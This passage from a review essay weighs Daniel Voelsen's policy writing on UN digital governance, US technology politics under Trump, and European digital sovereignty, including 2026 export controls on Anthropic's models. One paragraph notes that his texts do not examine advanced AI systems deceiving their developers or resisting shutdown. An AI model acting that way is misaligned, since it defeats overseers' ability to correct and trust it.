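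Voelsen and Voigt were also right to doubt the proposed fund to help poorer countries develop and use AI. The first draft set a target of $100 million. For comparison, they note that Amazon and Microsoft alone had already invested more than $40 billion in AI projects and data centres that year. The June draft dropped the target, and the Secretary-General was only to consult possible donors and report back. In the final compact, governments did not establish a fund but asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. In February 2026 Guterres was still appealing for a fund, with a target of $3 billion.

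Voelsen and Voigt's most serious criticism concerned the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The June draft invited the forum to hold an annual discussion on how everyone could help carry out the compact. They read this, in a deliberately pointed way, as a new hierarchy in which states set the goals and the IGF discusses how to implement them. They feared this would stifle civil society without restraining the large technology companies, since the draft contained little that could be used against those companies.

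This reading was plausible, but it gave a lot of weight to an invitation. In the final compact, governments called the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, though they still expected it to help implement their goals. They later made the forum permanent, just as its mandate was about to expire, which gave it a more secure place in the UN but no new powers.

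Governments adopted the compact on 22 September 2024. More than ten states had objected when the negotiators tried to settle the text by silent consent, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. On the day of adoption, Russia and a few allies proposed an amendment to the whole Pact for the Future. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, asked the Assembly not to consider the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to seven.

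In July 2024 Voelsen and Voigt concluded that the compact was unsuited to redefining the UN's role, because too much was vague or left to later negotiations. They saw an opportunity for Germany in those negotiations, especially in preparing a high-level review planned for the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. They also thought much would depend on whether countries like Germany kept the compact's commitments themselves.

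### Why many governments want a stronger UN

Governments in the global South have good reasons to want more decisions made at the UN. In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. Each of them has a vote in the General Assembly. Companies in richer countries develop most digital technology and earn most of the profits, and Voelsen and Voigt note growing fears of digital colonialism. They also say that poorer countries and civil society groups lack the staff and money to follow many parallel negotiations. A single UN process would be easier for them to attend.

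The multistakeholder model does not solve this problem, because a meeting open to everyone can still favour companies that can afford to send a large delegation. Voelsen holds that power needs justification, and by that principle countries that have to live with American or Chinese AI should have some say in it. The G7, which he recommends as a forum for like-minded states, can't give those countries a say.

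However, the UN gives equal votes to governments, many of which don't represent their people. In the 2023 submission, Voelsen warned that some states were using the UN to spread authoritarian ideas of digital order. In July 2024 he and Voigt thought the negotiations on a UN cybercrime treaty might fail, but the General Assembly adopted the treaty that December, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Human rights groups object that it could help repressive governments obtain data about their critics. The UN can therefore still produce binding digital rules despite deep divisions, but those rules may weaken the freedoms Voelsen wants to defend.

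### Planning without global regulation

In April 2025 Voelsen concluded that Europe should assume "the absence of effective global regulation" (translated) for the foreseeable future. President Trump was promising technology companies a free hand at home in return for political loyalty, so Voelsen did not expect the US government to accept binding obligations abroad. He thought no other state could put enough pressure on Washington to accept them. In his view, Europe could not build a global system without the United States, let alone against it, and would have to rely more on national and regional rules.

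His first evidence came from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the American delegation refused to sign even a non-binding declaration. Britain did not sign either, which he thinks was probably a concession to Washington. The British government gave other reasons, including that the declaration did not address national security enough.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, looked more cooperative, with the United States and China joining more than 80 countries in endorsing the final declaration. But the declaration's measures were voluntary, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether at the summit. The same month, the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

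Washington had already taken this position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan provided for testing advanced models for national security risks, but it said that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge American states' AI laws in court. His government may accept some limits on AI, but it has shown little sign that it would let other countries help set them.

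Voelsen's forecast about binding rules for AI has held up well, but he was too pessimistic about international institutions. In the same paper he warned that the United States might, in the worst case, help to bring down the IGF, but eight months later governments made it permanent by consensus. They also set up the AI panel over American opposition. Such a panel can give every government the same account of the risks, which is useful to countries without their own experts, but it cannot make an American company change or delay a product.

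Voelsen also leaves open what would count as "effective". In 2022 Stanzel and Voelsen expected the EU's planned AI rules to affect countries worldwide because of Europe's economic weight. If companies apply European requirements to the products they sell elsewhere, a regional law can have some of the effect of a global one. That depends on whether the EU enforces its rules despite American pressure.

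### Which questions of AI safety he covers

Voelsen and his co-authors treat AI safety mostly as a matter of how institutions use AI. They discuss poor data, discrimination, opaque decisions, autonomous weapons and the need for human control. Stanzel and Voelsen also discuss the security of AI systems and the danger of depending on an untrustworthy supplier. When Dickow and Voelsen wrote in 2018 that AI had "so far, largely escaped human control", they were referring to weak oversight of automated decisions, not to systems acting against their operators.

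None of these texts examines whether an advanced AI system might pursue aims its developers did not intend, deceive them or resist being shut down. They also do not discuss testing models for dangerous abilities before release, preventing their use to make biological weapons, or checking whether another country keeps to agreed limits on AI development.

These omissions matter for the 2025 forecast, in which Voelsen infers from the US government's general hostility to regulation that global AI rules are out of reach. He does not consider a narrow agreement on the most dangerous capabilities, which the United States and China might each accept for their own protection. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while agreeing on very little else. However, they could count each other's missiles from space, and governments would need a comparable way to check what happens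 inside a data centre.

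## How does he think Germany and the EU should gain digital sovereignty?

In 2021 Voelsen still saw an opportunity for Germany in the tension between American technology companies and their government. By April 2025 he thought the two sides had made a pact. In *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II*, he describes how company leaders stay loyal to President Trump and do not criticise his authoritarian ambitions, and in return he deregulates their industry at home and promotes their interests abroad. Joe Biden's government had used antitrust law to limit the companies' economic power, though it did not want to endanger their position in other countries.

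### Evidence for the pact

Much of Voelsen's evidence consists of favours that Trump and the technology industry did for each other. Elon Musk backed Trump's 2024 campaign with money, his reputation and his platform X, then received a government post that let him reorganise federal agencies. Cryptocurrency companies also supported the campaign. Trump, who had once dismissed their product as a gimmick, pardoned the operator of Silk Road, an illegal online marketplace, and announced a state reserve of cryptocurrencies. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta ended its independent fact-checking programme after the election. According to press reports, technology companies paid $1 million for a place at the inauguration.

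As further evidence, Voelsen says he knew of no case since the inauguration in which the company leaders had publicly criticised the government, even when it clashed with the courts or restricted the immigration that brings them skilled staff.

Voelsen infers that the pact exists. He writes that the companies "seem" willing to support Trump (translated), and he and Alexandra Paulus later call the pact "implicit". He also admits that it is not clear from public information why Trump chose J. D. Vance as vice president, although the technology investor Peter Thiel had promoted Vance's career for years. Fear could explain the companies' silence just as well, since Meta, Amazon and Microsoft faced possible antitrust restrictions, which Voelsen expected Trump to keep using as a threat. This matters to Europe because a frightened company may still try to protect its European customers, while a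 willing partner would help put pressure on them.

Later events only partly fit Voelsen's account. Musk publicly fell out with Trump in June 2025. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. The punishment fits Voelsen's account of a president who demands loyalty, but Anthropic's refusal shows that not every large company has accepted the bargain.

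### Pressure on EU digital law

Many of the EU's digital rules fall mainly on American companies, because those companies dominate the European market. The Digital Markets Act limits the market power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act sets rules for how platforms deal with illegal content and disinformation. Voelsen feared that Washington would demand that the EU repeal many of these rules or suspend them for American companies. In February 2025 Trump had ordered a review of "unfair" treatment of American companies abroad and had explicitly mentioned the EU. At Davos he had compared European regulation to an extra tariff. Vance had asked during the campaign why the United States should protect Europeans through NATO if they regulated companies like X.

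Voelsen expected that if the EU gave in, American companies would entrench their position and leave European competitors little room to grow, and right-wing populists would make even more use of unregulated platforms. He thought the EU could keep its rules, but only if it was prepared for a long conflict in which Trump might raise tariffs or reduce security cooperation. He doubted that Europe was united enough for this. Italy's prime minister was considering Starlink instead of the EU's own satellite project, and governments disagreed about encryption and about how to deal with X and TikTok.

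The EU has continued to enforce the Digital Markets Act, fining Google €890 million in July 2026. Trump responded by ordering an investigation under Section 301, an American trade law that allows tariffs against unfair practices (Ingham 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). He had already threatened 100 per cent tariffs on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Voelsen was right that the conflict over digital law would spread into trade. However, the tariffs the US proposed for the EU and 13 other economies in November 2026 concerned excess manufacturing capacity, so they are not evidence for his argument.

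### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

*Unpacking European Digital Sovereignty*, a 2026 policy brief from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, calls digital sovereignty "a highly ambiguous concept" with normative, economic and geopolitical sides. Voelsen's version is fairly narrow. He wants Germany to use research funding, public contracts and private investment to build up its own capabilities and buy hardware and software from a wider range of suppliers, but not to aim for national self-sufficiency. He expects the effort to take decades and to require reliable funding throughout.

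For the short to medium term, he sets Germany the more limited goal of making its essential digital infrastructure secure enough that the US government cannot use it as leverage. He counts public administration, communications networks, digital identities and the platforms on which people debate politics as essential. Microsoft could endanger public administration in large parts of Europe just by withholding security updates.

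Voelsen compares the size of this task to Germany's exit from nuclear power and its break with Russian gas. He expects similar domestic resistance and substantial extra costs, at least at first. In *The Return of Power Politics to the Market*, Hilpert, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) put the rise in gas prices after Russian supplies stopped at 80 per cent, which shows how expensive it can be to wait until a supplier cuts off deliveries. The comparison gives a better idea of the political effort than of the technical work, because gas from another country heats a house in the same way, while an authority that leaves Microsoft has to reorganise its work.

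### Two scenarios of American pressure

In their March 2026 chapter in the volume edited by Lippert and Mair, Paulus and Voelsen turned this general advice into a plan for a crisis, drawing on two workshops that SWP held in 2025. They call their scenarios thought experiments and consider open confrontation improbable, though no longer impossible.

In the more restrained scenario, the US demands that European troops secure a "peace treaty" for Ukraine that Trump and Putin have negotiated alone, and that Denmark sell Greenland for a symbolic price. The EU refuses. Over the following weeks, several German authorities lose access to their cloud-based office programs, and carmakers have to cut production because their cloud services are failing. A disinformation campaign blames the German government. The US government says nothing in public, but tells the German government through diplomats that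 more restrictions will follow unless Germany persuades other EU members to give in.

Open confrontation starts with a financial crisis and a leaked chat in which senior European Commission staff insult Trump. American companies withhold software updates, and the US military's Cyber Command exploits the resulting weaknesses to disrupt EU institutions. European companies have only restricted access to American cloud services, especially for AI. The US government also takes back control of ICANN.

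To prepare for either case, Paulus and Voelsen recommend generous cybersecurity budgets for all levels of public administration, so that some protection remains even if many systems become vulnerable. They also want authorities to plan and practise working without computers. The Commission, in their view, should monitor the large American platforms closely so that it can quickly punish violations or exclude a platform from the European market. They see these steps as a way to gain time, because lasting remedies such as support for open-source software, a European database of software vulnerabilities and new technology partnerships with countries like Japan would take effect only in the long term.

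They also list ways Europe could put pressure on Washington. European governments could recruit skilled technology workers from the United States, cancel contracts with American companies, introduce a digital tax, and restrict or ban American streaming services. They could also use export controls to withhold products that American industry needs, such as chipmaking equipment. In an open confrontation, they could nationalise the European operations of American companies, including their data centres. Several of these measures are meant to make the companies' pact with Trump less attractive to them.

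Paulus and Voelsen do not estimate what the measures would cost Europe or say what should trigger most of them. For nationalisation, they cite the Netherlands, which used emergency powers against the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025. But China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers warned of production stoppages, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

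### What governments did in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three months after the chapter appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening but kept its less powerful models available. The government soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

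This resembles the restrictions on AI in the confrontation scenario, and several European politicians drew the same lesson from it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the shutdown as the first effective use of an American "kill switch" for AI. But Washington made no demands of Europe. Officials told Anthropic that they were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, while some observers suspected another attempt to punish the company. The order shows that the US government can cut off a service overnight, but it is weaker evidence that the government would do so to extract a concession from an ally.

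Ukraine's experience is better evidence for that. *Digitale Außenpolitik* (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, 2026), citing a Reuters report, recounts that American negotiators threatened to restrict the country's access to Starlink during talks about a minerals deal in 2025. Ukraine needed the satellite service to defend itself against Russia. As in the restrained scenario, the Americans privately threatened to withdraw technology to get an unrelated concession. The US government has mostly threatened the EU with tariffs instead.

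The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the Anthropic order. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and estimates the investment at €422 billion over ten years, but has not settled who will pay. It also plans to bar cloud companies that fail new sovereignty criteria from sensitive uses, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". By Voelsen's priorities, a tenth could be enough to begin with, provided it covers the systems a government cannot do without. The money and the data centres belong to his long-term programme and would have been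 little help in June.

The German government's coalition agreement commits it to digital sovereignty but also stresses the partnership with the United States. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), the campaigner Markus Beckedahl accuses the government of courting Amazon and Nvidia in the belief that American data centres in Germany will tie the two countries together. He writes that the federal government pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licences and invests only a small fraction of that in alternatives. German intelligence services are also to share secrets through Google's cloud software. They would control the system themselves, but Beckedahl points out that they would still need Google's updates, a kind of dependence that Paulus and Voelsen had warned about.

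### The limits of state control

In April 2026 SWP published another chapter by Voelsen, "Technology and the Geoeconomic Calculus of Governments", in the volume by Hilpert and colleagues. Geoeconomics is the use of economic and technological means to pursue foreign and security policy goals. Voelsen is sceptical of governments that see technology mainly this way, because they tend to assume they can steer its development and that one country's gain must be another's loss.

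Voelsen argues that innovation fits badly with state planning. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and many promising projects fail. Researchers also need an open society and exchange across borders. But governments have to show voters what public money has achieved, so they often fund work that promises quick results. Voelsen prefers the approach of DARPA, the American military research agency, which pays for ambitious long-term projects. Germany has had a similar agency, SPRIND, since 2018. Its 2024 budget was €220 million, about a fifteenth of DARPA's.

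States also find software harder to control than physical goods. They can set and enforce detailed rules for a car, but manufacturers can now change cars through software updates after selling them, and programs cross borders far more easily than machines. Voelsen's main example is how the United States has restricted exports of powerful chips to keep advanced AI out of China. He thinks the controls have probably slowed China somewhat. But in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a model that attracted wide attention, and it had apparently responded to the chip shortage by improving its software.

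One company's success cannot show how far China would have come with unlimited chips. The Anthropic order also limits the argument, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse access to anyone, even if competitors can copy or reinvent the software. The United States may therefore lose its technological lead and still be able to cause serious trouble for its customers.

Voelsen calls companies awkward instruments of foreign policy. They sell worldwide partly because customers do not regard them as political, so a government that uses them too openly damages their business. The largest can challenge even powerful states, and a company without real competitors may stop innovating. Washington and Beijing have to give their companies enough freedom to succeed abroad without letting them become too powerful at home.

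Voelsen recommends a long-term innovation policy and stricter application of EU competition law, perhaps with new powers. Competition law could weaken the dominant companies and make room for others, and Europe could justify it by its own economic principles rather than by power politics. He still expects a conflict, because the US and Chinese governments would both see such a policy as an attack on their position. Trump's reaction to the Google fine suggests that Voelsen is right.

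### Do the two chapters fit together?

In the April chapter, Voelsen warns that zero-sum thinking could become self-fulfilling, because the more states act on it, the more influential it becomes. He wants Europe to respond to the United States and China without further distorting markets. A month earlier, he and Paulus had suggested that Europe might ban American streaming services and nationalise data centres. If other governments copied these measures, the result would closely resemble the world he warns against.

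The two positions are compatible if governments use competition law and innovation policy in normal times and reserve coercion for emergencies. Paulus and Voelsen suggest most of their measures for use "should a conflict arise", and nationalisation only for open confrontation. A government can prepare export controls without using them.

But the chapters do not draw this line clearly. Europe could start recruiting American researchers and cancelling contracts at any time, and Paulus and Voelsen say that Washington is already applying pressure. A threat also deters only if the other side knows about it, and Washington could read even a contingency plan as hostile. In the introduction to the April volume, Hilpert and Lohmann describe how one state's defensive preparations can look threatening to another, which then makes its own. Voelsen would need to say which American actions justify coercion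 and when Europe would stop. Without such limits, his warning about self-fulfilling rivalry also applies to the measures he lists.

Aline Blankertz (2026) of the SINE Foundation makes a related criticism in *Digitale Souveränität*, arguing that the EU's sovereignty plans copy Trump's logic that might makes right and even deepen Europe's dependence. She wants people to shape digital technology collectively for the common good. Her criticism applies more to the coercive measures Voelsen proposes than to the rest of his programme, in which open-source software and competition law play a large part.

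### Cost, China and escalation

Leaving American suppliers would be very expensive. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* puts the possible cost of European technological sovereignty at more than €4 trillion, almost ten times the Commission's €422 billion, at a time when Europe also has to rearm. Voelsen concedes that the costs would be substantial but gives no figure. He and Paulus reply that Europe has been living on a "dependency dividend", the money it saves by relying on American technology, and should ask whether this is still a good deal. He also wants much less than a complete replacement. Even so, a government cannot judge whether the deal is good without an estimate of what the protected systems would cost.

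Abandoning American technology too quickly could also make Europe less secure. According to the German Marshall Fund, most of the practical large-scale substitutes in the short term are Chinese. Voelsen's call for a wider range of suppliers would help little if the new ones were Chinese, and he treats Chinese technology as a danger, calling TikTok no less problematic than its American competitors. American tools also help protect European networks. Mythos was regarded as the most successful model at finding unknown software vulnerabilities, so losing it deprived European defenders of a useful tool.

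The German Marshall Fund article goes further and argues that Europe should not treat the United States and China as equivalent risks. American companies can fight their government in court, and Microsoft has promised to sue if Washington orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Chinese companies are required by law to help their country's intelligence services and have hardly any way to object. The article therefore recommends "managed interdependence", in which Europe and the United States jointly identify the technologies that need sovereign control and keep trading in the rest.

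Voelsen does not answer this argument directly. In April 2025 he described Trump's attacks on the separation of powers, which give reason to doubt that American courts will remain a reliable protection. The Anthropic case supports both sides. The company criticised the order publicly, which would be much riskier in China, and it regained permission within three weeks. But it still had to cut off its customers the same evening. Even if a lawsuit can end an unlawful shutdown, a hospital could lose its software in the meantime. Managed interdependence would also require a US government that keeps its agreements, which Paulus and Voelsen do not expect for the foreseeable future.

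Paulus and Voelsen accept that European pressure could also make a conflict worse, but argue that this danger makes it all the more important to prepare measures in advance and fund them properly. This is a good argument for backup systems, which protect Europe whatever the US does, but it is less convincing for a digital tax, given Trump's threat of 100 per cent tariffs.

Europe has some leverage. American chip designers need Dutch lithography machines and German lasers, and American mobile networks rely heavily on Ericsson and Nokia. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that the dependence is less one-sided than it looks, but that the United States has far more leverage in defence. Voelsen's SWP colleagues Sascha Lohmann and Johannes Thimm write that the EU held back its counter-tariffs in the trade dispute partly because it feared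 Washington would abandon Ukraine. As long as Europe needs American weapons and intelligence, it may have to leave its strongest technological measures unused.
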